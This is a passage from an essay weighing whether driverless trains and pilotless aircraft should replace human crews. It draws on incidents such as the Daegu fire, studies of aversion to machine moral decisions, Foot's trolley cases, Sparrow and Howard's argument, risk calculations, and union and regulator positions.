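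Controllers could have brought a driverless train to Huntingdon, as Johnson and Pape did, if they had been able to see the carriage and change the route. Controllers already choose where an unattended metro stops after a passenger alarm, and Pape was not on the train either. Johnson contributed his knowledge of the route and a calm account of what was happening. LNER (2025) quotes him as saying that any other driver would have done the same, because drivers practise for emergencies and learn where to stop. A railway could train its controllers for this too, but they would depend on a working radio link and on somebody telling them about the attack.

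The attack is a poor basis for deciding how many staff to employ. British Transport Police call violence on trains "incredibly rare", according to The Straits Times' *Man convicted of UK train knife rampage* (2026), and a railway should not count on a customer host to fight an armed man. The ordinary reason to have an attendant is to help a passenger who collapses or panics, which happens far more often than an attack and requires much less of the employee.

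### A driver who left

In Daegu, South Korea, having a driver in control made an emergency worse. On 18 February 2003, a man set fire to an underground train at Jungangno station. The driver did not report the fire promptly, and a few minutes later a second train pulled in alongside. The fire spread to the second train, and the power went off before it could leave.

The driver of the second train told passengers over the loudspeaker to stay in their seats while he tried to find out what to do. Controllers eventually told him to get out. He fled with the master key, and removing it cut the battery power that worked the doors. The fire killed 192 people, most of them from the second train. A court later jailed both drivers.

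The passengers needed someone to open the doors and tell them to leave. The driver could have done both, and he was in the same danger. That danger gave him a reason to save the train only while he thought he could, and then a reason to run. A pilot in flight cannot run, so shared danger gives a pilot a much stronger reason to protect the passengers than it gives a train driver.

The driver's conduct was only one cause of the disaster. The carriages were full of flammable material, the controllers let a second train into a burning station, and the designers had made the doors depend on a key that the driver could take away. Automation could have prevented some of this, for example by stopping the second train before it reached the station and releasing its doors if the power failed. A trained attendant who ordered people out could have saved many of the other passengers.

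Zitouni helped people although he had no control over the train, while the driver in Daegu had control and trapped passengers. Two cases cannot show how staff usually behave, but they do show that passengers who value care should ask what the staff have practised and what the equipment lets them do, as well as whether someone in uniform is on board.

### Attendants on the Docklands Light Railway

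On the Docklands Light Railway, attendants check tickets, close the doors and answer questions while the train drives itself. If the automation fails, they can drive from a panel at the front.

This gives passengers almost everything the French and Dutch participants asked for. It also spares staff the long hours of monitoring that people do badly. An attendant who rarely drives will not drive as well as a professional driver, but that matters less on a slow urban railway, where the train can creep to the next station or wait for help.

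An attendant cannot prevent every attack. The man who stabbed people near Huntingdon had stabbed a teenager on a Docklands train early the same day. The railway also has to pay someone to staff every train, and cannot add trains at short notice unless staff are available. Avoiding these two problems is among the main reasons for removing drivers.

Instead of putting an attendant on every train, many unattended metros have staff who move between stations and trains. They can reach a train quickly on a line with a station every two minutes. A long-distance train may be 20 minutes from the next station, and a tunnel or snow can delay help much longer. The case for an attendant on every train is therefore stronger on the long-distance services where people are most reluctant to accept automation.

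### A pilot who would die too

Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's engines, but they know the pilots are on board with them. A pilot who would die in a crash has a reason to check the weather, report a worn part and refuse to take off.

Pilots are more likely to be in a fatal crash than any of their passengers. Suppose each flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal crash, about 50 times today's rate. A passenger who took 160 flights in a lifetime would have a 0.16% chance of being in one, while a short-haul pilot who made 15,000 flights over a career would have a 14% chance. The passenger might never notice that flying had become so dangerous, but pilots would notice because colleagues would be dying.

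A remote pilot who caused a crash could lose their job and licence and feel guilty, but would not die. The fear of losing those things and of feeling guilty may well be enough to make them careful. Air traffic controllers and railway signallers are responsible for many lives while working at a desk, and nobody suggests that they would be more careful on board. Nobody seems to have measured how much more careful pilots are because their own lives are at risk. The difference may be small, since most people already want very badly not to kill 150 passengers. A remote pilot also cannot smell smoke or feel a vibration, but having less information would not make them care less.

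Shared danger does not protect passengers from an operator who wants to die, like the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525. It also does not ensure that someone stays in charge. On Christmas Eve 2024, the driver of a French high-speed train died by suicide when he jumped from the moving train, which an automatic system then stopped. popculture.pages.dev's *400 Passengers Onboard High-Speed Train Survive Near-Miss After Driver Jumps from Cab* quotes the French transport minister as saying that the incident could have been more serious if the driver had wanted to derail the train.

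A machine has no fear of death and needs none, because it does not get bored or hurry to get home. The people who build and maintain it do get bored and hurry, so if shared danger is a useful motive, they should be the ones to face it. Before the year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail at midnight on 31 December, a Chinese official announced that the heads of the country's airlines would have to be in the air on New Year's Day. Although the executives could not have flown the aircraft, they could make sure that somebody had checked the computers.

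### Evidence of care, or solidarity

The pilots' presence is evidence that people who know the aircraft think it is safe. Anyone who knows the aircraft's condition and is free to refuse to board could provide the same evidence, even without controlling the flight. Flight attendants on a pilotless airliner would share the danger on thousands of flights, so their union would have good reason to study the accident figures. But flight attendants know less than pilots about engines and software, so an airline might also have to let an engineer they trusted inspect the records.

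A pilot's willingness to board is most useful as evidence of safety while a machine is new. After 30 million flights with fewer deaths than human crews would have caused, the machine's record is much stronger evidence. Passengers who wanted a pilot on board only as evidence of safety should then stop caring whether one is there.

Some people might still want a human at the controls because they feel that a person responsible for their lives should accept the same risk, just as they expect a captain to leave a sinking ship last. A good accident record cannot satisfy this wish for solidarity. The wish is reasonable, since people often value being in something together even when it doesn't change the outcome. But having a human aboard is enough to satisfy it, because a flight attendant shares the passengers' risk as much as a pilot does.

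If solidarity were the only reason for having a pilot on board, the airline would be paying someone to risk their life so that passengers felt less alone. At one fatal accident per 10 million flights, a pilot who made 15,000 flights over a career would have about a 0.15% chance of being in one. Many people would accept that risk for a good salary, but it would still be an odd thing to ask of someone who has no work to do.

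Sharing the danger can also bias a pilot. If an aircraft has to come down and the pilot must choose between endangering people on board and endangering people on the ground, the pilot has a personal interest in protecting those on board. A remote pilot or a machine would not have this interest.

### Foot's tram driver and pilot

The British philosopher Philippa Foot described two emergencies in her 1967 essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In the other, a pilot whose plane is about to crash has to decide whether to steer from a more inhabited area to a less inhabited one.

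Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She contrasted him with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he has somebody executed for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man. Most people are appalled at the idea, though here too one person would die instead of five.

She explained this by saying that we have a stronger duty not to harm people than to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he has to choose between killing five and killing one. If the judge refuses, he fails to save five people whom others kill, but to save them he would have to kill somebody himself.

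A machine could follow Foot's answer for the tram and the aircraft. If the vehicle were going to hit somebody anyway, the machine would take the path it estimated would kill the fewest people. It might estimate this better than a pilot, who has only a few seconds to look out of the window. But Foot asked which choice is right, and some people think it also matters who makes it.

### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

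*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited on Mechanical Turk. In most of the studies, some participants read about a human who made a decision, and others read about a machine that made the same decision. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or machine to decide.

| Decision | Outcome participants read about | Human | Machine |
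|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in a car | None given | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | None given | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Whether to perform a risky operation on a child | The child dies | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| The same operation | The child recovers | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | Four children die instead | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Participants rated the machine lower every time, even when its decision turned out well. In another version of the missile study, a successful strike raised approval of both the officer and the machine but did not measurably narrow the gap between them. So people were not simply assuming that the machine would choose badly in that case. They may still have thought the machine less reliable in general, since one good outcome is weak evidence about its next decision.

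The descriptions in some studies favoured the human. Participants read that the doctor and the officer had a great capacity for compassion, while the machine was "totally lacking" in it. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the missile study without these remarks, they got almost the same ratings as before, with 2.8 for the officer and 1.7 for the machine.

The researchers suggest that people object because machines lack a full mind. Participants thought the machines had some ability to think and plan, but almost none to feel pain, fear or happiness. These ratings statistically explained much of the difference in acceptability. This is only a correlation, and participants who disliked the machine may have rated it low on everything. When the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, people thought it slightly more able to feel but found its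 decisions hardly more acceptable (2.4 against 2.3). Giving an aircraft an expressive voice would therefore probably not solve the problem.

People did accept machines as advisers. When asked who should decide about the child's operation, 64 of 100 participants chose the doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the machine. An adviser would help a pilot decide where to take a sick passenger, but a pilot whose engine fails just after take-off has no time to ask for advice and think it over.

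One study comes close to the question of a machine that is better in an emergency. Its 201 participants chose between a doctor and a machine. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, only 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the machine, and the other 28% chose the doctor, whose decisions failed five times as often. Most participants therefore gave up their preference for a human when they saw that it would lead to deaths or worse health.

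A higher success rate did not significantly change the ratings in the version of the experiment where each participant rated only one decision-maker. Participants read about either a doctor or a machine, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and learned that doctors averaged 75%. The machine scored 2.5 on average and the doctor 2.9. An airline would therefore do better to show passengers the accident rates of its machine and of human pilots side by side than to advertise that its machine is very safe.

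Later research is more mixed. In 2022 Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels reported that people objected to algorithms making moral trade-offs largely because they expected the algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, whatever else was at stake. People also objected to human employees trained to decide this way, and objected much less to an algorithm that did not maximise. Passengers may therefore object more to how they expect a machine to make decisions than to its being a machine. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes work by Michael Laakasuo suggesting that people may even find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey to respect a patient's autonomy.

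None of these experiments involved an aircraft or a train, but they are good evidence that many people want a human to make life-and-death choices, and that most of them will let a clearly better machine choose instead. The experiments cannot show that people are right to want a human. A human pilot may take such a decision more seriously because they understand what death means, but that doesn't help the people on the ground if the pilot picks the wrong field for an emergency landing.

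### Deciding in advance and in public

People set a machine's rules long before an emergency, so engineers, regulators and the public could discuss whether a falling aircraft should head for the emptiest ground, hear from people who live near airports, and change the rule if it seemed unfair. A pilot has to choose alone in a few seconds, while frightened and with a personal stake in the result. Two pilots in the same position might choose differently, so who survived would depend on which of them was flying.

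Choosing a rule before an emergency can also be fairer, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Suppose an emergency will kill either one person or a group of five, and each of the six people is equally likely to be the one on their own. Each person's chance of dying is one in six if the aircraft always heads for the one, and five in six if it always heads for the five. All six, including the person who later dies, would have reason to agree to the first rule beforehand.

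That argument fails if the same people are always in the smaller group. A rule that sends falling aircraft towards thinly populated ground puts the danger on farmers near the runway, who may never fly and who have less chance of benefiting from the rule than people in the city. They could reasonably ask for compensation, or for flight paths that spread the danger more evenly.

Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, addressed this problem for cars in its 2017 report. The report allows general programming to reduce the number of people injured, but forbids setting victims off against one another or distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. In 2020 the two psychologists who ran the nine studies reported that most people, when given the option, likewise wanted self-driving cars to treat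 everyone equally.

The commission allows a program to lower everybody's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger, but it does not allow a car to sacrifice a particular person to save several others. This distinction, which resembles the example of the six people, is its answer to an apparent conflict between its first two rules, since a machine that reduces the number of victims seems to weigh one group against another. A machine in an emergency cannot always respect the distinction, because once its cameras show one person in a field and five on a road, the possible victims are known.

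The commission also said that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not. In aviation, this rule would protect people on the ground, such as a family on a beach, because unlike the passengers they did not choose the flight and do not benefit from it. An aircraft with 150 people on board might then have to ditch in rough water even if landing on the beach would kill fewer people in total. Foot's reasoning would favour landing on the beach. Both positions are thoughtful, but a manufacturer would have to program the aircraft to follow one of them.

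Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar choice in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. An aircraft that is already falling is a different case, because there may be no path that spares everyone. But the ruling shows how seriously a court may take the difference between limiting harm and planning to kill.

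The best objection to deciding in advance is that a company that programs a thousand aircraft to head for the one person has planned that death, unlike a panicking pilot. The commission partly agreed. It held that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an answer that is beyond ethical dispute.

The objection favours the pilot less than it may seem to, because pilots have to be taught what to aim for, and an airline that deliberately teaches them nothing has also made a choice. An unforeseen detail may call for an exception to the rule, but the pilot has to notice that detail in time. In an engine failure at 900 metres, the public rule is probably fairer, and the pilot has little chance of improving on it.

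Many moral decisions in transport allow minutes to think and to ask the people affected. Diverting a plane to save a sick passenger delays 200 others, and moving a train with an attacker on board to a platform may endanger people there. A person on the ground could choose the destination and leave the flying or driving to the machine. This would keep human judgement in these decisions without giving anyone the power to seize the controls in the last seconds.

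## Should the wish for a human operator prevail over greater safety?

If a machine handles emergencies better than any crew, keeping a human in control can lead to deaths the machine would have prevented. The International Air Transport Association counted 244 deaths on board airliners in 2024. If machines could have halved that number, about 120 people died that year because of the wish for pilots. Nobody could say which passengers the machine would have saved, so no family would know it had grounds for complaint.

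### Sparrow and Howard's case against human drivers

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue for removing human drivers from cars. They hold that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger others without their consent. Societies let drivers endanger others because people need to travel. But the public resents risks that travel does not require, which is why laws against drink-driving have strong support.

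Sparrow and Howard argue that once driverless cars are safer for other people than cars with drivers, anyone who drives adds an unnecessary risk and is "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They conclude that human driving should then be illegal. By the same reasoning, it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push governments towards a ban on human driving. An injured person could sue a driver for taking the wheel when the car would have driven more safely by itself. The person could also sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel, since the manufacturer could foresee that some owners would use it and crash. In a footnote, Sparrow and Howard say they believe their conclusions extend to other passenger vehicles once driverless versions are safer.

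### Why the argument is weaker for professional crews

Sparrow and Howard start from 1.25 million road deaths a year, about 5,000 times the number of people who died on airliners in 2024. If crews have one fatal accident in 5 million flights and a machine has one in 10 million, the crews add only one fatal accident in 10 million flights, even though being twice as dangerous as the machine may make them sound as bad as drunk drivers.

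Sparrow and Howard admit that the law already lets drivers impose risks that a lower speed limit would remove. So a risk is not wrong just because somebody could avoid it. Its size and what people gain by accepting it also matter. A modest benefit might justify the small extra risk of keeping a professional crew, but not a doubling of deaths on the road.

The people at risk are also different. An airliner rarely kills anyone on the ground, and a metro on guarded track endangers hardly anyone outside the train, so most of the possible victims are passengers, who chose to travel. A pilot who endangers passengers with their agreement is still putting other people at risk, but wrongs them less than a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian.

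One objection to driverless cars is weaker for aircraft. A few young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most. A careful driver who switched to such a car would be at greater risk. Sparrow and Howard note that some philosophers would therefore wait until the car was safer than most drivers, or even than the best one. But airline passengers do not choose their crew, so their risk depends on the average across all the crews they might get. However, a machine that was safer than the world average might still be less safe than crews at the safest airlines. A regulator could therefore require the machine to be safer than the crews it would replace.

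### Choosing a slightly riskier flight

Suppose a passenger has a 1 in 10 million risk of death on a flight with pilots and a 1 in 20 million risk on the same flight without them. Choosing the flight with pilots adds a risk of 1 in 20 million. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as one non-stop flight. On that estimate, the extra risk is the same as driving about six miles. People drive that far to eat at a restaurant they like, so a passenger who accepts the same risk for the comfort of having a pilot is not being reckless.

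Passengers on the same aircraft cannot choose individually whether pilots control it, so those who want pilots impose them, and the added risk, on those who would prefer the machine. Children on board do not choose at all, but their parents choose for them, and we already let parents accept some risk for their children, for example when driving them six miles to a restaurant. A stronger objection is that people on the ground share the added risk but get neither the journey nor the comfort of a human in control.

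### Consent from people who cannot opt out

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) recommends that car designers consider how vulnerable people are, whether they take a risk voluntarily and whether they have consented to it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) sets out how developers could argue that a system is ethically acceptable. As part of the argument, they would have to show that people whose autonomy is at risk have enough information and a real chance to agree or opt out.

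Passengers can avoid a pilotless flight if another airline flies the route with pilots, but commuters who depend on a single metro line and families who live under a flight path have no such choice. Nobody asked those families to consent to human pilots either, and airlines could not fly at all if everyone at risk had to agree.

Public decisions have to take the place of individual consent here. People who pay for a railway and depend on it should have a say in how it runs, even if they choose a slightly less safe option. They already make such choices when they spend money on more frequent trains instead of better level crossings. This is a good argument against imposing driverless trains on an unwilling city, but it equally supports letting a city have them if it votes for them.

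### When the wish rests on a mistake

Most passengers in the Kingston survey who objected to pilotless aircraft dropped the objection when asked to suppose that these aircraft had a better safety record. They apparently wanted pilots because they thought pilots gave them the best chance of arriving alive. If they are wrong, a government that keeps pilots for their sake exposes them to more of the danger they wanted to avoid.

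However, officials should not assume that everyone who disagrees is mistaken. Early passengers would have good reason to doubt an airline's safety figures. A government should publish the evidence, let independent experts check it, and then see how many people still want a pilot. Their preference deserves some weight, because better information would not remove it.

Supporters of automation may reply that people will accept it once they have tried it. Passengers kept using Line 1 of the Paris Métro after it lost its drivers. But people also get used to things that are bad for them, so a railway or airline can't justify a change merely by predicting that nobody will mind later. A trial is fairer if passengers know about it, can travel another way and can still reject it at the end. The railway in Yokohama brought drivers back within days of its accident, which an airline that had dismissed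 its pilots could not do.

### When the machine kills different people

A machine can save lives overall and still kill people who would have lived with a human in control. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that reducing total deaths may still be unethical if it makes one group safer and another less safe. For example, automated cars might save their occupants but kill more cyclists. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical driving system that reduces total deaths but kills more emergency workers at road accidents.

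In the earlier metro example, the machine cut deaths from 110 to 70, but deaths in tunnel fires rose from 20 to 40. The people who died in the fires could not have known beforehand that they would be there. Every passenger faced a risk from both obstacles and fires, and their total risk fell, so they had reason to prefer the machine before they boarded. The exception would be passengers whom fires endanger much more than others, such as wheelchair users who could not walk out of the tunnel, because their total risk might have risen.

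In the invented figures below, the machine shifts risk from passengers to people on the ground, perhaps because it attempts to reach land more often when the engines fail.

| | Deaths with crews | Deaths with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 100 | 50 |
| People on the ground | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 104 | 58 |

The machine saves 46 lives, but people on the ground now face twice the risk so that passengers can be safer. Their complaint is fair, and Sparrow and Howard's argument supports it, because human pilots would be safer for third parties. The manufacturer should change how the machine chooses a landing place before anyone decides to keep the crews and lose those 46 lives. If the machine could be made no more dangerous than a crew to people on the ground, it would still save 40 lives even if ten more passengers died as a result, and neither group would face more risk than with a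 crew.

The objection that a machine would kill different people than a human crew would is weaker if no group's risk rises. Keeping human crews also determines who dies, since some passengers who die under them would have survived with the machine in control. Those passengers are harder to identify, but their deaths matter just as much.

### Extra road deaths after September 2001

A safer aircraft does not protect people who refuse to board it and die in a road accident instead. Gigerenzer studied a similar case in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected some people to drive because they were afraid to fly, and some of them to die in road accidents.

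After the September 11 attacks, air travel fell by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December from the same months a year earlier. Driving, which had been growing by 0.9% a year before the attacks, grew by about 3% in the year after them and then by only 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place, growth rose from 1% to 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

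Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted slightly for the trend in early 2001. He found 317 extra fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the next nine. From these he calculated about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked aircraft. He stressed that this figure was an estimate, because a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

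The estimate may be too high. About 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and driving grew by about two percentage points more than usual. If deaths rose in proportion, roughly 800 more people would have died, about half of Gigerenzer's figure. The timing also fits imperfectly. There were more extra crashes per month in 2002 than in late 2001, even though growth in driving on rural interstates had slowed by then.

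In an earlier study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer examined only the last three months of 2001 and put the increase in road deaths at 353. Other researchers, who used the trend from 2000 to 2001 as their baseline, put it at 1,018 for the same months. The subtitle of a critique with the same main title raises the question of whether his result is "an example of the ecological fallacy", which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. Nobody recorded how many people drove because they were afraid to fly, so we cannot tell whether the people who died on the road had avoided flying.

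The effect also depends on what people use instead. After the Madrid commuter train bombings of March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and more experience of terrorism. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that Londoners travelled less on the Underground after the bombings of July 2005, and examined whether bicycle accidents rose as a result.

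These studies are fairly good evidence that fear can lead people to choose a more dangerous form of transport, but they do not show how many people would avoid a pilotless aircraft. Fear of terrorism faded within about a year in the United States. Reluctance to fly without pilots might fade sooner as people got used to pilotless flights, or last as long as airlines offered no alternative.

### How many passengers can switch to the road?

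The flight described earlier carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death with pilots and a 1 in 20 million risk without them. Suppose the same trip by car carries a 1 in 1 million risk. With pilots, 100 million passenger trips would lead to 10 deaths. The table shows what happens to those 100 million trips if the airlines remove the pilots.

| Passengers who drive instead | Deaths in the air | Deaths on the road | Total |
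|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 5 | 9.75 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |

If about 5% of passengers switch to driving, the extra road deaths cancel almost all of the safety gain, and at 5.3% they cancel all of it. Even with an aircraft that never crashed, total deaths would rise if more than 10% of passengers drove instead.

The longer the journey, the fewer passengers need to switch to driving to cancel the safety gain from pilotless aircraft. If 12 miles of driving is as dangerous as a flight, a 300-mile drive is 25 times as dangerous, and the gain disappears when only 2% of passengers switch. But few people would drive 2,000 miles to avoid a pilotless aircraft, and nobody can drive across an ocean. Where people can take a train that is as safe as the pilotless aircraft, switching to it causes no extra deaths.

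In the Kingston survey, 19% of people said they were unlikely to fly without pilots even if the safety record was better. If a quarter of them drove instead, almost 5% of all respondents would switch to the road. The others might stay at home, take a train or eventually fly. But cheaper tickets would attract some people who now drive. If 2 million trips moved from the road to pilotless aircraft, about two fewer people would die. An airline that removed its pilots and kept all the savings as profit, instead of cutting fares, would therefore miss a chance to save lives.

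This calculation gives governments a reason to consider people's wish for pilots even when it is mistaken, because someone who drives because of a false belief faces the same danger as anyone else on the road. That reason supports delaying the change or offering an alternative, but it weakens as people come to accept the machine.

### Five compromises

An operator does not have to choose between full human control and none at all.

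| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attendants without control | Help and company on board | Wages, and no one on board to correct the machine |
| Remote supervision | Human judgement in slow decisions | A control centre and a radio link that can fail |
| Crewed and crewless services | Passengers' choice | Higher fares with a crew, and some lives |
| Cargo first | Time to find faults without passengers on board | Years of delay, and risk to people on the ground |
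| A human role with a time limit | A fallback while the machine is new | The expense of both systems, and possible harm from overrides |

Attendants who don't control the vehicle suit trains better than airliners. In the European survey, far more people chose a driverless train with an attendant than one that needed no staff, though a railway would save less money by keeping attendants than by running trains without staff. Airliners already carry cabin crew, so keeping them costs nothing extra, but it may not satisfy passengers who want a pilot.

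Remote supervision is poorly suited to sudden emergencies. Sparrow and Howard think that a remote operator watching many cars would be even less likely than a person on board to understand what was happening. A pilot on the ground would have the same problem if an engine failed just after take-off. Remote supervision makes more sense when there are several minutes to decide, such as when choosing where to take a sick passenger.

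Offering both crewed and crewless services keeps the most people from driving instead. Suppose that 20% of passengers choose flights with pilots and the rest fly without them. In 100 million trips, two people would die on the crewed flights and four on the crewless ones. That total of six is only one more than if everyone flew without pilots.

In 2017 UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year. Airlines then carried about 4 billion passengers annually, so the saving was roughly $9 per passenger. Someone who wanted pilots might therefore pay about $9 more for a slightly more dangerous flight. People on the ground would bear a tiny part of that danger because of someone else's preference, and Sparrow and Howard's argument counts against imposing it on them.

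Some routes have only one flight a day, so passengers couldn't choose between a piloted and an automated flight unless the airline added another. On metros, trains share the same track, so those with drivers would keep the automated ones from running as close together as they otherwise could.

Flying cargo first would reveal faults before passengers were on board. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists fully autonomous cargo aircraft among the emerging types of business that could challenge regulators. FlightGlobal reports that Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury called the freight version of the A350 a possible "candidate" for flying with one pilot, though he said Airbus was not developing it for that purpose.

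But cargo operators would need a long time to complete the 15 million flights without a fatal accident that would show a machine to be no worse than human crews. Testing on cargo flights also protects only passengers. People on the ground, whom Sparrow and Howard care about most, would still be exposed to the machine when it was least tested.

EASA has studied a plan by manufacturers for one pilot to fly the cruise while the other sleeps. Both pilots would be on duty for take-off and landing, but nobody would check the lone pilot in between. Another option is to keep a pilot with an override for the machine's first few years in service. The regulator should decide in advance what evidence would justify removing the pilot, such as a record showing that overrides caused more disasters than they prevented. Otherwise the airline might remove the pilot early to save money, or the union might keep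 the pilot there long after the override had made flights more dangerous.

For a new metro, the best starting point is probably to have attendants on board who do not control the train. In aviation, it would be better to automate cargo flights first and then let passengers choose between flights with and without a pilot. That would save most of the lives that automation could save, without forcing people who want a pilot to drive instead.

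### What pilots' unions want

Pilots' unions oppose even the first step of removing one pilot. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, sets out the position of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the American and Canadian union for which he writes. ALPA wants at least two qualified and rested pilots on the flight deck at all times, and calls their contribution "irreplaceable". It says it will oppose smaller crews in any form or under any name. Taken literally, this would rule out a pilotless aircraft however safe it proved.

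The union has had some success. Francis reports that 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot rule. ALPA also says it obtained wording to stop federal money from supporting smaller airline crews. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, recalled talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026, and said the push for smaller crews had stalled. He will begin a second term in January 2027, and AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* lists opposition to single-pilot airliners among the union's plans.

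In August 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper to ICAO, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. It describes flying with one pilot during cruise as an economic idea that solves no safety problem. The federations point out that new pilots learn from experienced ones by working beside them throughout the flight. They also argue that the change would raise airlines' costs rather than lower them, but give no figures. If they are right about costs, airlines would have little reason to want the change.

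Neither Francis nor the federations argue that the two-pilot rule should protect pilots' jobs, but AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes the unions as concerned about job security as well as safety. ALPA has more than 80,000 members who could lose work, so its confidence that nothing can replace a second pilot deserves some suspicion. But its members also know the cockpit better than almost anyone, and EASA's researchers confirmed several of their worries.

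The European Cockpit Association's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)* is worded more cautiously. The association, a federation of European pilots' unions, says that automation is not yet mature enough for one pilot to fly safely, so it might change its position if automation improves.

### What manufacturers and EASA want

The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* quotes Airbus as saying that its plan could help pilots on long flights balance work and rest better. ALPA replies that countries with tired pilots should improve their rules on rest. They could both be right that fatigue is a problem, but only Airbus's solution would let an airline fly some long routes with fewer pilots.

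AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* reports that Christian Scherer, who headed Airbus's commercial aircraft business until the end of 2025, considered flying with one pilot technically feasible. He thought it was in effect the same as flying with none, because the aircraft would have to cope if the only pilot collapsed. This undermines the idea that removing one pilot is a modest step. A regulator that approved the aircraft would already have decided that the machine could finish the flight alone. Keeping the remaining pilot would then need another justification, such as catching the machine's mistakes or reassuring passengers.

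Airlines would gain most directly from lower crew costs, but it was manufacturers who approached EASA about smaller crews. They could sell new aircraft to airlines that wanted those savings.

EASA found the case for one pilot in the cruise unproven, so it will now concentrate on a "smart cockpit" that reduces pilots' workload, monitors their alertness and detects incapacity. It will not consider smaller crews until these technologies have proved beneficial on flights with two pilots. Passengers would therefore become safer in the meantime, whatever EASA later decided about the second pilot. But these flights cannot show directly how the technology would perform without pilots, because when a crew corrects a fault in seconds, investigators can only estimate what would have happened if nobody had been there.

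EASA's plan for 2026 also includes rules to make artificial intelligence in aviation trustworthy, with some decisions due in 2027 and 2028. The rules will build on EASA's guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, so they are unlikely to allow an airliner with no human in control.

### Drivers' unions and the cost of converting railways

In London, the dispute is mostly about power and money. In 2026 Laila Cunningham, the mayoral candidate for the right-wing party Reform UK, threatened to automate every Underground train unless the unions and the city's transport authority started "working for Londoners". Bennett reports in *Union warns of industrial action over driverless Tube trains* that the RMT, the largest rail union, promised "mass industrial action" in response. The union said driverless trains would be unsafe and that its members had helped save lives after the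 July 2005 bombings. It credited station staff as well as drivers, so the example supports having trained people nearby more than having a driver in the cab.

The two sides also disagree about the cost. The RMT says that converting just three lines would cost about £20 billion. Cunningham, in *Sadiq Khan has let the unions run London and everyone knows it*, says that the whole network would probably cost more than £20 billion, but that each day of strikes costs the economy £50 million to £100 million. On her figures, automation would have to prevent at least 200 to 400 strike days to pay for itself by preventing strikes alone. At five strike days a year, that would take at least 40 to 80 years. Automation might not prevent every strike, because attendants and controllers can strike too. More frequent trains and savings on drivers' wages would have to make up most of the difference.

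American cities face a similar choice. In October 2026, KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* reported that Washington had advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one of its lines, while Los Angeles was considering a new automated line. Unions oppose automation, and officials disagree about whether lower labour costs would repay the initial expense. Washington switched off its automatic features after a crash killed nine people in 2009, and restored them only in the past two years. Honolulu, whose line was built to be driverless, has reported no crashes or injuries. A new line avoids the cost of converting old tunnels and trains, and it doesn't displace existing drivers.

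Losing a job is a serious harm, but if human drivers cause more deaths than the machine, the railway should replace them and use some of its savings to retrain them, offer them work as attendants or pay for early retirement. Unions have the most influence over these terms before a railway orders its trains. Drivers in Dublin met in September 2026 to discuss how to respond to automation, according to *Public transport drivers tease out how to respond to a future* (Tranum, 2026), although the Irish government says it has no current plans to automate the city's trains, trams or buses.
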